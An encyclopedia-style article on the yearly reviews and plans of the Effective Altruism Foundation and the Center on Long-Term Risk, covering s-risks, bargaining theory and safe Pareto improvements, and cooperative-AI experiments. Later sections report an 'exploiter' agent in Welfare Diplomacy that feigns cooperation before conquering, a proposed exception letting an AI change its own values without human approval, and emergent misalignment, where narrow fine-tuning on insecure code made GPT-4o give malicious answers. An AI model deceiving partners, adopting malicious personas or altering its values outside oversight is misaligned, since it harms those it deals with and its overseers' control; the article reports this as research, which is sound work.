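# The annual reviews and plans of the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk

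## The posts and the organisations that wrote them

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research charity in London that tries to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced artificial intelligence, especially those in which enormous numbers of beings suffer. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. CLR began as a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). Most winters since 2018, first EAF and then CLR have published a post reviewing the past year, setting out plans for the next, or both. Staff write these posts, so each is an organisation's own account of its work.

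### What an s-risk is

The term "s-risk", short for a risk of astronomical suffering, is central to all the posts. In a fundraising post of December 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk defined it in plain terms as covering futures in which a large share of all sentient beings end up "locked into intense states of misery, suffering, and despair". A footnote gives the technical definition, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering.

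The term applies only to events that would cause a large amount of suffering relative to expected future suffering, which is the average across possible futures, weighted by their probability. A war or famine can be as terrible as anything in history and still fall far short. The threshold also depends on one's outlook, because the more suffering someone already expects in the future, the larger a catastrophe must be to qualify. Human extinction is different because it need not involve suffering on this scale.

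CLR wrote in the same post that it "currently" believes lock-in scenarios most likely involve transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation profoundly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us*, on its website, gives the general reason that these systems may shape the world so deeply that they could do harm on an unprecedented scale. It names two sources of trouble, harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. It also counts possible artificial minds among the beings whose suffering matters. Including them affects how large the problem could be, because CLR's researchers have mostly had in mind risks that become astronomical through artificial sentience, though they leave room for causes nobody has thought of yet.

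This rests on a moral view the posts call suffering-focused ethics, which is that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. CLR did not ask its donors to share this view. In its December 2022 post, it gave two other reasons a donor might support its work. A donor might think the future's expected value is too low to justify putting survival ahead of quality, or might be persuaded by how few people work on s-risks.

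### From a student group to a charity

The Center on Long-Term Risk told its own history in that post and warned that its account was "somewhat stylized/simplified". The account starts in 2011 with a student group in Switzerland. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), CLR's direct predecessor, followed in July 2013. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, an outside chronology that Issa Rice began, the essayist Brian Tomasik ran a Facebook poll that month to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and FRI spent nothing. In 2014 it spent $28,422, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. In 2015 two predecessors of EAF, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out FRI's activities.

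The organisation's own documents differ slightly on when its central idea, "s-risks", originated. CLR later said the term was coined in 2016, but the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* lists developing and introducing the concept among the achievements of 2017. Both dates have some basis, since David Althaus and Lukas Gloor published a paper on risks of astronomical suffering in September 2016, and Max Daniel presented s-risks at an effective altruism conference in Boston in June 2017.

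For some years this research was one of many activities at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). *Our plans for 2017* describes a busy campaigning group. EAF had filed popular initiatives for the fundamental rights of primates in Basel, for vegan menus in Lucerne, and for Zurich to spend one per cent of its budget on effective development aid. It also ran conferences in Berlin and collected donations from professional poker players through its project Raising for Effective Giving. A year later EAF concluded that it had grown too fast without enough long-term planning. It spun off its animal work as two independent organisations, Sentience Politics and the Sentience Institute, but kept a small project on the suffering of wild animals. Its plans for 2018 still gave FRI only a third of the provisional budget and also covered community building, fundraising and the wild-animal project.

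In December 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) named s-risks from advanced AI as its current focus and announced that it would hand most of its community building in the German-speaking countries to other groups. According to CLR's later history, the side projects ended in 2019, after which the organisation worked "exclusively on research". The change looked more gradual at the time. The plan for 2019 still included raising several million dollars a year for other charities, and EAF kept passing tax-deductible donations to charities abroad until a German platform took over, as EAF reported in *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF's donation regranting service*.

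On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and EAF stopped using its own name except for its legal entities. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that staff found the FRI name "confusing and grandiose" for a small group, and that outsiders had told them the same. British law restricts the word "institute", which mattered after the move to London. The word also suggested a body that mainly publishes academic papers, but the group also made grants and advised people on careers. The EAF name described community work that the foundation no longer did, and people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate British organisation. The team considered more than 600 ideas for a replacement. They left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism.

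At the end of 2021, CLR's operations moved to an independent charity registered in England and Wales. EAF stopped operating in 2025. Its home page now directs supporters to CLR as the group that carries on a similar mission.

### Ten posts and three gaps

A director usually signed these posts. Jonas Vollmer posted the plans for 2019 and 2020. Stefan Torges, who became co-executive director in 2018, posted the next three: the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2021 and review of 2020, *CLR's annual report 2021* (Center on Long-Term Risk), and the December 2022 fundraiser. Jesse Clifton wrote the review of 2023 as executive director and stepped down in January 2025. Clifton's successors, Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook, wrote *2025 Plans* (2025) together. Taylor left that August, and Cook wrote *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) alone. Two mid-year newsletters, *Summer Update 2025* (Center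 on Long-Term Risk, 2025) and *Summer Update 2026* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), have no byline. Most of the dates below come from the *Center on Long-Term Risk* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site where effective altruists publish.

| Date | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2018 | Jonas Vollmer | Effective Altruism Foundation: Plans for 2019 |
| 23 December 2019 | Jonas Vollmer | Effective Altruism Foundation: Plans for 2020 |
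| 8 December 2020 | Stefan Torges | Center on Long-Term Risk: 2021 Plans & 2020 Review |
| 26 February 2022 | Stefan Torges | CLR's Annual Report 2021 |
| 9 December 2022 | Stefan Torges | Center on Long-Term Risk: 2023 Fundraiser |
| 13 December 2023 | Jesse Clifton | Center on Long-Term Risk: Annual review and fundraiser 2023 |
| February 2025 | Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook | Center on Long-Term Risk: 2025 Plans |
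| Summer 2025 | No byline | Summer Update 2025 |
| 4 December 2025 | Tristan Cook | Center on Long-Term Risk: Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025 |
| Summer 2026 | No byline | Summer Update 2026 |

Two of these posts have different titles on CLR's website. The annual report for 2021 is called *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* there, and the 2023 fundraiser is called *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*. That title describes the fundraiser post better, since more than half of it is a review.

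Three EAF documents predate the series. The plans for 2017 include highlights and mistakes from 2016, the review of 2017 is longer than most later posts, and the plans for 2018 appeared on the EA Forum in December 2017. FRI has a chapter in each, and no separate yearly review by FRI has been found.

The forum also lists no review of 2024. Its list goes from the review of 2023 to Clifton's 31 January 2025 announcement of the leadership change, and Taylor and Cook's February 2025 post contains only plans. This is the most awkward gap for anyone comparing promises with results, because the only accounts of what became of Clifton's December 2023 plans are passing mentions in later posts.

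As of early December 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had not published a review of 2026 either. In August, the newest item on its *Updates* page was the summer newsletter, and its transparency page, which CLR revised in October, stops at 2025. The absence may mean very little, since most earlier reviews came out in December.

### From lists of mistakes to short overviews

In the early posts, the Effective Altruism Foundation admitted its mistakes. The review of 2017 listed ten, including an overestimate of the foundation's own funds and a custom software system that it commissioned and then rejected. The foundation remarked that all nonprofits make mistakes and few are open about them. The list for 2018 had five entries, the first being that the foundation had put too little effort into pulling its internal work together and publishing a research agenda. It also thought it had changed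 strategy too slowly and had left its operations staff under excessive pressure. The post on 2019 also included an overview of mistakes.

By then the organisation was adopting a second method. It would review each year by answering what the Center on Long-Term Risk called "a set of deliberately vague performance questions", an idea it took from the self-evaluations of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. There were four:

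- Has the group built the long-term capacity to have an outsized influence on research and on the people who shape the future?
- Has its work, in-house or elsewhere, led to research progress that helps reduce s-risks?
- Has the research reached its intended audience, and has that audience engaged with it?
- Is the organisation healthy, with a working board, staff in suitable roles, sound policies, enough money and good morale?

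Torges put these questions to the team at the end of 2020 and concluded from the answers that the gains were mostly in capacity and internal progress, and much less in public research. For 2021, senior staff wrote the assessments and included lists of publications and activities. In the post on 2022, each research team assessed its own work, covering whether it had made relevant progress, whether the work had reached its audience, and what feedback it had received. The team working on the causes of conflict reported "significant progress", the researchers on other topics reported "moderate" progress, and the community builders reported "modest" growth.

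A vague assessment has some advantages here. A count of papers would be misleading because the group keeps much of its work private, and a numerical score would reward whatever is easy to publish. But nobody defined "moderate" progress beforehand, so a reader cannot tell whether the team fell short of it.

Still, because of the questions, staff had to write something under awkward headings. Under feedback, for example, the Center on Long-Term Risk had to report that its main series of public posts on AI conflict "didn't get much engagement". CLR then stopped using the questions. Clifton called the review of 2023 a "brief overview", and Cook used the same phrase two years later. Both reviews opened with a sum of money that CLR hoped to raise and closed with a request for donations. The plans for 2019 also had a fundraising target, but the later reviews contained less self-examination. The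 EA Forum's estimated reading time is thirteen minutes for the December 2022 post and four for the December 2023 post. The shorter reviews still included admissions, such as Clifton's remark that community building had been slow, but not in a section of their own.

### Staff as their own judges

CLR's leaders repeatedly acknowledged that self-assessment was a weakness. In December 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation planned to test a measure of FRI's output that would combine the type of publication with ratings by internal and external peers, but its review of 2018 gave no such score. In December 2020 CLR promised to seek the judgement of outside experts, and was considering surveys, interviews and close assessment of particular pieces of research. Fourteen months later it wrote: "We currently do not conduct any systematic evaluation of our research". It blamed a lack of staff time, and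 added that its unusual priorities made evaluation hard in any case. In the post on 2022 it described a looser practice of submitting articles to journals and conferences and asking outside researchers to comment on drafts. This brings in independent judgement, but only on work that CLR chooses to show.

The posts contain systematic figures for events. For instance, when CLR asked fellows in the 2021 summer research programme whether they would recommend it to a friend, they gave an average score of 9.9 out of 10. This is good evidence that they enjoyed the summer, but weak evidence about the research.

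The posts contain little outside opinion. In a comment on the plans for 2019, a reader asked what evidence there was that EAF's research had been useful. The reply mentioned the good reception of Daniel's talk and citations by the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, along with a criticism that the work was often "too long and broad". CLR collected testimonials for its December 2022 fundraiser. The one from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, was less warm than testimonials usually are. Soares was glad that somebody was doing the job and credited CLR with "small amounts of legible-to-me progress", but wished it would spend less effort on "obvious dead-ends". Only the finances have a formal external check. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) includes a report by independent auditors.

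Outside evaluation is also difficult because much of CLR's research is unpublished. In a footnote to its posts on both 2021 and 2022, CLR explained that it considers "raising the salience of s-risks as potentially harmful", so it leaves much of its research unpublished, which makes an informative public review difficult. The footnote does not specify the harm. Given CLR's interest in threats, part of the concern may be that extortionists gain by knowing what their victims most dread.

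The policy is reasonable if the danger is real, but it does not explain all the missing work. In 2022 most of the conflict team's research had not reached its intended readers because, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said, much of it was unfinished. Two other researchers had "a large number of unpublished ideas to be written up". A year later Clifton wrote that CLR had built up "a lot of research debt", and that most of its work on one line of bargaining research was non-public. In December 2025 CLR again reported that much of its work on when to intervene against s-risks remained non-public, but it gave no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was caution or delay.

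## Theoretical research on conflict and cooperation

In December 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation planned to study decision theory and bargaining in AI systems, and what it called "fail-safe measures". Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, and the foundation wanted to know which theory a given AI design implicitly follows. Fail-safe measures limit the damage when a system goes wrong. The plan's example was the surrogate goal, which designers add to an agent so that anyone threatening the agent will target that goal instead of what the agent originally values.

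The foundation also promised a research agenda for 2019. The agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), came out in instalments from December 2019 and in full in January 2020. It is about how powerful AI systems could avoid destructive conflict, coercion and other harmful failures to cooperate.

### Why conflict came first

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its preface to the agenda that s-risks could arise through malevolence, accident or conflict, and called conflict "among the most important, tractable, and neglected" of these sources. It worried most about threats against altruistic values. If an agent cares about suffering, someone who wants concessions from it can threaten to cause suffering, and advanced AI could make it possible to carry out such a threat on an enormous scale.

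Readers disagreed about how much this proved. A commentator for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that conflict was the most plausible route to an s-risk, since an indifferent AI would have little reason to make people suffer when it could get rid of them. But the commentator recommended the agenda mainly to people with suffering-focused ethics, and thought other safety research would do more good according to most other ethical views. Another reader objected that an s-risk didn't require conflict, because if a civilisation spanning galaxies used 0.01% of its resources for simulations that contained suffering, the total suffering could exceed all that has occurred on Earth. The commentator answered that the remark about conflict had referred to the very worst cases, where something optimises for suffering. So the case for putting conflict first is stronger for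 the worst s-risks than for s-risks in general.

The agenda starts from the puzzle of why two rational sides might go to war. Fighting harms both sides, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Clifton took three explanations from the political scientist James Fearon: the sides may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement, they may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they may be fighting over something indivisible.

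Indivisibility is the weakest of these explanations. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute a territory worth *d* to each. A would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. If they fight, A can expect *pd* − *c* and B can expect (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If both trust a simulator of the war, they can let one simulated run decide who gets the whole territory. A then expects *pd* and B expects (1 − *p*)*d*, so each is better off by *c* than if they had fought. That leaves commitment and private information as the main problems, and most of CLR's later theory concerns commitment.

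### Commitment races and bargaining failure

Being able to make a binding promise usually helps people cooperate, but it can also start a commitment race, in which each agent gains by binding itself first. Clifton's example is the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

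Transparency might help, because a country that watches its rival closely may spot a doomsday device under construction, but it might also hurt, because a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk gave a more modern example in 2026, in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Checking the other's commitment takes time, so neither AI learns of it until both successors are bound. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands clash, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

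In its review of 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a related problem, "bargaining failure". A game can have several stable outcomes, or equilibria, and two competent AIs may settle on different ones. They may also start from different prior beliefs. CLR thought AI developers could reduce the danger by coordinating on these features of their systems. It promised a post on the governance problems involved, and Torges published one in 2021.

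The team spent much of 2021 building game-theoretic models of conflict for its own use. In its plans for 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk promised more rigorous write-ups of how conflict between agents could lead to s-risks. It published a series that year on when technical work could reduce such conflict. At the end of 2023, Clifton reported significant progress on how commitment races lead to conflict, which researchers had not understood precisely before. A promised paper from that work, on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), came out in March 2024.

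### How a safe Pareto improvement works

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, no matter how the original bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer explained the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. CLR listed an early version of the paper among its public research for 2020, although both authors were at Duke University.

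Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts. Each commission chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each commission will raise an army whatever it expects the other to do. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

The parliaments can improve on this without predicting what the commissions will do. Each tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The instructions apply only if both parliaments give them, since otherwise a country could cheat by arming. The table shows the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

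| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument assumes that the commissions never pick an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. If so, they will make unarmed demands exactly when they would have made armed ones. Every result stays the same except war, which becomes a harmless outcome worth 1 to each country. The parliaments do not need to know how likely war was, which is useful because there is no agreed way to predict which equilibrium the players will choose.

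The false payoff of −3 is essential. If the commissions used the true value of 1, each would do better by demanding the desert no matter what the other did, so both would demand it and get 1. That is better than war, but worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2 because its rival backed down, so the change would no longer be safe.

A surrogate goal applies similar reasoning to threats. For example, an AI's designers might make it dislike the manufacture of some worthless trinket. A blackmailer could then threaten to make trinkets instead of threatening to hurt people, and if the AI refused to give in, carrying out the threat would harm nobody. For this to work, the AI must be as likely to give in to the trinket threat as to the original one. The trinket threat should also be slightly easier to carry out, so that the blackmailer has a reason to switch.

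SPIs do not exist in every game, and they can be hard to find. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has one under their assumptions is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let players commit to pay each other, destroy some of their own gains or trade with an outside party. In randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments between players, made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable. With an outside party, an SPI exists in almost any game where one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

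### Why bargaining must stay unchanged

Suppose two AIs, A and B, reach agreement with probability 0.8. Agreement is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, and a fight is worth −10 to each. A's expected payoff is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, and B's is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. If a harmless outcome worth 0 to each replaces the fight and they still agree as often, A's expected payoff rises to 4.8 and B's to 3.2.

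However, disagreement now does little harm, so both have less reason to compromise. If they fail to agree with probability *q*, A expects 6(1 − *q*) and B expects 4(1 − *q*). A is worse off than before once *q* rises above about 0.53, and B once it rises above 0.7. A can end up worse off even if they disagree no more often. If B took advantage of the reduced harm to insist on a split of 3 for A and 7 for B, and they still agreed 80% of the time, A would expect only 2.4.

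Both AIs therefore have to bargain as if failure still meant −10. In its 2026 research agenda on SPIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk considered two ways to make this precise. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused the SPI. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. For example, an agent that would demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the first standard, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known of the refusal in advance. CLR has not settled whether the stricter standard is necessary.

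*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether each agent would choose an SPI for itself. The agents act through programs that can respond to each other's commitments. If their original demands clash, the programs use "renegotiation" to look for an outcome that both sides prefer to the one they were heading for. In an example from CLR's agenda, A demands half the influence over a successor AI's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but instead of B setting off the device, each tries to seize control, which is still a conflict but a less destructive one.

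According to CLR's agenda, the paper shows that under certain conditions each agent prefers such an SPI, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. These conditions are demanding, since agents must commit independently of each other, be able to check exactly how the other would have acted in different circumstances, and not expect those who refuse SPIs to punish those who accept them. CLR also thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. Simpler promises might be easier to check. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied commitments that others can verify afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

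### From theory to proposals for AI companies

By the end of 2023, CLR was working on how to make surrogate goals credible to other parties and "counterfactual", meaning that AI systems would not adopt them anyway. Two years later, it had started drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) more likely. For 2026, it planned to turn the drafts into "fully fleshed-out, concrete, practical asks".

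CLR expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without any help, but fears that early systems or their developers could rule out the option by mistake. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human.

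In February 2026 CLR held a workshop on its proposals. Outside participants stressed that CLR needed clearer concepts and tests for plainly bad behaviour in current models. The agenda of April 2026 took up both points and described a more modest pitch, in which CLR would ask companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort and would not push for burdensome changes to training. CLR had planned to make practical requests in 2026, but by mid-year it had mostly produced another research agenda. It also reported a short evaluation of models, a post on the underlying game theory and a benchmark under construction, but no finished proposal, and said that "very limited capacity" was holding the work back.

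### Malevolent actors and distant cooperation

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made malevolence its second focus area for 2021, after David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote about the dangers of malevolent people in power. CLR said it would assess how important the area was and publish a post on how AI systems might come to want to create suffering. Work slowed because a key staff member was ill for most of 2021, and CLR's list of publications for that year does not include the post. The closest later publication was a 2023 post on making AI systems less likely to be spiteful.

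Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does, because its choice is evidence of theirs. Accepting this idea could mean acting on a compromise between the values of many agents across the universe. For 2022, CLR planned for Emery Cooper to study what ECL implied for choosing causes, and for Daniel Kokotajlo to study whether future agents would cooperate in this way by default. Kokotajlo built a model of ECL but left for OpenAI early that year. CLR said that Cooper would prioritize writing up the existing work in 2023. Clifton's review of 2023 does not mention ECL.

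### The overseer's manual

The "overseer's manual" appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) posts for several years, which makes it a good test of whether CLR's plans became usable outputs. CLR introduced it in December 2022 as a hypothetical guide for people overseeing the training of AI, and planned to keep developing it in 2023. The aim was to stop AI systems from locking themselves into disastrous ways of bargaining.

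A year later Clifton thought the team knew enough to write basic recommendations on how to implement SPIs and when to leave difficult bargaining decisions to wiser successors. Clifton planned to draft them "over the next few months", with plenty of comment from outside researchers.

The next substantial report came in December 2025, when the Center on Long-Term Risk said it had written "distillations of previous internal work" on a manual for avoiding serious mistakes in acausal trade, which is bargaining between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. The distillations were for collaborators in that field and included a post on how AIs might need to be "wiser". Three years after the first mention, no post had announced a finished manual for the people who train AI systems. The subject had also narrowed from bargaining in general to one of its most speculative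 forms.

### Doubts about whether any of it helps

In its review of 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk conceded that its best candidate interventions were either "indirect", such as doing more research, or "non-robust", and so needed more study before being used. Some staff had begun reading about decision-making under deep uncertainty after long discussions of how efforts to shape the far future might do great unintended harm.

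These doubts led Clifton to step down. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement of January 2025, Clifton said that "we are clueless about the sign" of interventions against s-risks, meaning that we cannot tell whether they reduce or increase expected suffering. The three conceptual researchers, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a similar view, but the other staff and the board had not.

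This is a stronger claim than saying that the future is uncertain, because someone who is clueless can't act on a best estimate and has no good basis for saying even whether an action will do more good than harm. CLR's own research shows how this could happen. An attempt to make AI conflict less destructive might encourage tougher demands or leave a cooperative AI open to exploitation. Even if researchers could weigh those effects, there may be others that nobody has thought of. Clifton thought the same problem might apply to efforts to improve welfare in general, and was moving towards funding animal welfare work without being confident that it avoided the problem.

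Taylor and Cook, the new leaders, agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that CLR was probably unaware of many important considerations. They also named a difficulty particular to s-risks. The outcomes CLR wants to prevent are unlikely in absolute terms, so an intervention's side effects in more likely futures could outweigh the good it does in the rare ones. Even so, they remained "convinced that CLR's mission of s-risk reduction should continue", and planned to refine the strategy. They explained how they would respond to the problem, but not why they thought Clifton's conclusion was wrong.

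Their practical response was a line of research called "strategic readiness", which Taylor and Cook described in February 2025 as working out when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. To identify the conditions in which CLR should act, they expected to sketch near-term AI developments, plan for different scenarios and model the effects of interventions.

By December the Center on Long-Term Risk had developed tools for judging whether its own interventions might make things worse, and had written a memo on what makes an intervention "robust". For 2026, it planned to study how its work could backfire, watch for real-world signs that it was time to act, and hire one researcher for continuity.

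The Center on Long-Term Risk showed some of the same caution in its SPI agenda, which DiGiovanni, who had shared Clifton's doubts, was leading by 2026. It argued that SPIs are unusually robust because they leave each side's demands unchanged, which avoids both tougher bargaining and easier exploitation. But it warned that efforts to keep SPIs possible could have large harmful side effects, such as delaying commitments that would have supported SPIs. That was one reason it chose to look for narrow, unambiguous failures in current models. This choice addresses some known ways the work could backfire, but not considerations nobody has thought of.

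Strategic readiness itself was less prominent by then. In its summer 2026 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk described only two research streams, on SPIs and language model personas. It listed one summer fellow working on broader s-risk strategy.

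## Experiments with learning agents and language models

CLR's early experiments used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error alongside one another. The experiments were part of cooperative AI, research on how AI systems and the people using them can cooperate and avoid damaging conflict.

### When notions of fairness clash

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) imagined two companies that separately train negotiating systems, which then bargain with each other. Both systems may aim for a fair deal and still fail to reach one because they have different standards of fairness.

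The simplest example is a version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. A utilitarian, who wants the highest total, prefers Bach (5 against 4). An egalitarian, who cares about the worse-off player, prefers Stravinsky (2 against 1). A third rule is to maximise the product of the two payoffs. Under this rule the players should toss a coin, since the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. All three rules are reasonable, so agents that follow different ones can repeatedly choose different concerts.

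The team trained agents on four games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated Bach or Stravinsky, and two games in which players collect coins on a grid. The prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game have one obvious way to cooperate, and agents trained separately usually found it. In the other two games, separately trained agents that shared a notion of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that did not share one did much worse.

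The effect could be large in the harder coin game. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two notions of fairness. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, and two agents that disliked inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 when the roles were swapped. One role gains more from the coins that players collect together, so presumably the agents clash only when the one that dislikes inequality has the role that gains less.

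The team then built agents that could switch to another notion of fairness when they detected that their counterpart was following a different one rather than acting selfishly. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one. But a flexible agent ends up accepting a stubborn counterpart's terms. Stastny and colleagues considered this tradeoff fundamental, and it resembles the commitment races in CLR's theoretical work, where an agent gains by refusing to yield.

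The experiments used small, simple environments in which each agent knew the other's rewards and the researchers had written the list of fairness notions in advance. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, accepted the paper. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned follow-up work on normative disagreement for 2022, but neither of its next two reviews describes any.

### The move to language models

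In December 2022 CLR said it was developing the first cooperative AI dataset for evaluating large language models. Three months later, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) published a dataset matching that description in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. It contains 786 short scenarios, 241 written by people and 545 by a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each scenario has the structure of a simple game, such as a prisoner's dilemma or a choice of how harshly to punish someone who broke an agreement.

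These scenarios were surprisingly hard to write. The researchers rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas they had paid people to write. They hired contractors to check the machine-written scenarios, then checked a sample of the contractors' work and found mistakes in 85% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers did publish the dataset, but its prisoner's dilemmas are of doubtful quality.

Among the GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones tended to choose more cooperative actions. One of these models initially gave cooperative advice in 29 of 36 trial conversations. The researchers then argued against its advice, sometimes by saying that the other party was an enemy, and it changed its recommendation in only 12. The models also behaved much the same whether a scenario described a single meeting or an endless series, although in game theory this can determine whether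 cooperation is rational. They had some strategic understanding, since the largest model cooperated far less when told to act as a game theorist, but by default it seemed to follow ordinary norms of fair dealing without working out the incentives.

*Welfare Diplomacy* tested models in a longer and more competitive setting. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over territory, and the first to hold 18 "supply centres" wins. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules so that each winter a player earns points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and nobody wins outright. Everyone can therefore do well by disarming, but players can also gain by attacking a country that has disarmed.

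They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with copies of the same model playing all seven countries. GPT-4 did best, and it and Claude 2.0 achieved more welfare than players that moved at random, but many of the others did no better than random. Models captured fewer centres from one another than they did under the standard rules.

The researchers also built an "exploiter". It played like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a program trained for conquest, and finally disarmed to collect points on its new territory. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models kept disarming next to an aggressive neighbour and attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had attacked. Like the flexible agents of 2021, they could cooperate with a willing partner but couldn't respond effectively to an unwilling one.

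The evidence is thin, with five games per condition and fewer for the exploiters, and the models are now several generations old. The paper was a joint project. Gabriel Mukobi, the first author, was at Stanford, Hannah Erlebach worked on it as a CLR summer fellow, and Jesse Clifton was one of two supervisors.

CLR also ran small exploratory tests on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, looking for behaviour that deserved closer study. In that year's review, Clifton reported no results from them and thought it "a bit unclear" how much CLR could learn from current models about the systems it wanted to influence. Clifton still wanted the team to practise running evaluations before more advanced models arrived. CLR planned to write an empirical research agenda in early 2024. It later mentioned a "Measurement Research Agenda" as the forerunner of its work on personas.

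### Why personas won

In February 2025 Taylor and Cook wanted CLR to become known by the end of the year as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks. They named three contenders:

- Personas: how models develop broad patterns of behaviour, such as attitudes to risk or to acquiring resources, and how developers' choices affect them.
- Multi-agent dynamics: how models behave in long interactions and negotiations with each other.
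- AI for strategy research: how to get future AI assistants to help with conceptual work, which Taylor and Cook expected AI companies to neglect.

They planned to decide by the end of March, based on each option's tractability, fit with the team and opportunities for collaboration. By summer CLR was working on personas, although multi-agent dynamics was closer to what it had studied for years. No post compares the three options on those criteria.

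In December the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave two reasons for its interest in personas. It believed malicious personas are an alignment failure that is "especially concerning from an s-risk perspective", and that thinking in terms of personas helps researchers reason about how training generalises. The first reason fits the debate over CLR's earlier agenda, since a malicious AI would have a motive to cause suffering and an indifferent one would not.

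CLR also had a head start because the researcher Niels Warncke was a lead author of the original paper on emergent misalignment, according to CLR's summer 2025 newsletter. The paper came out in February, the same month as the plans.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Warncke and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

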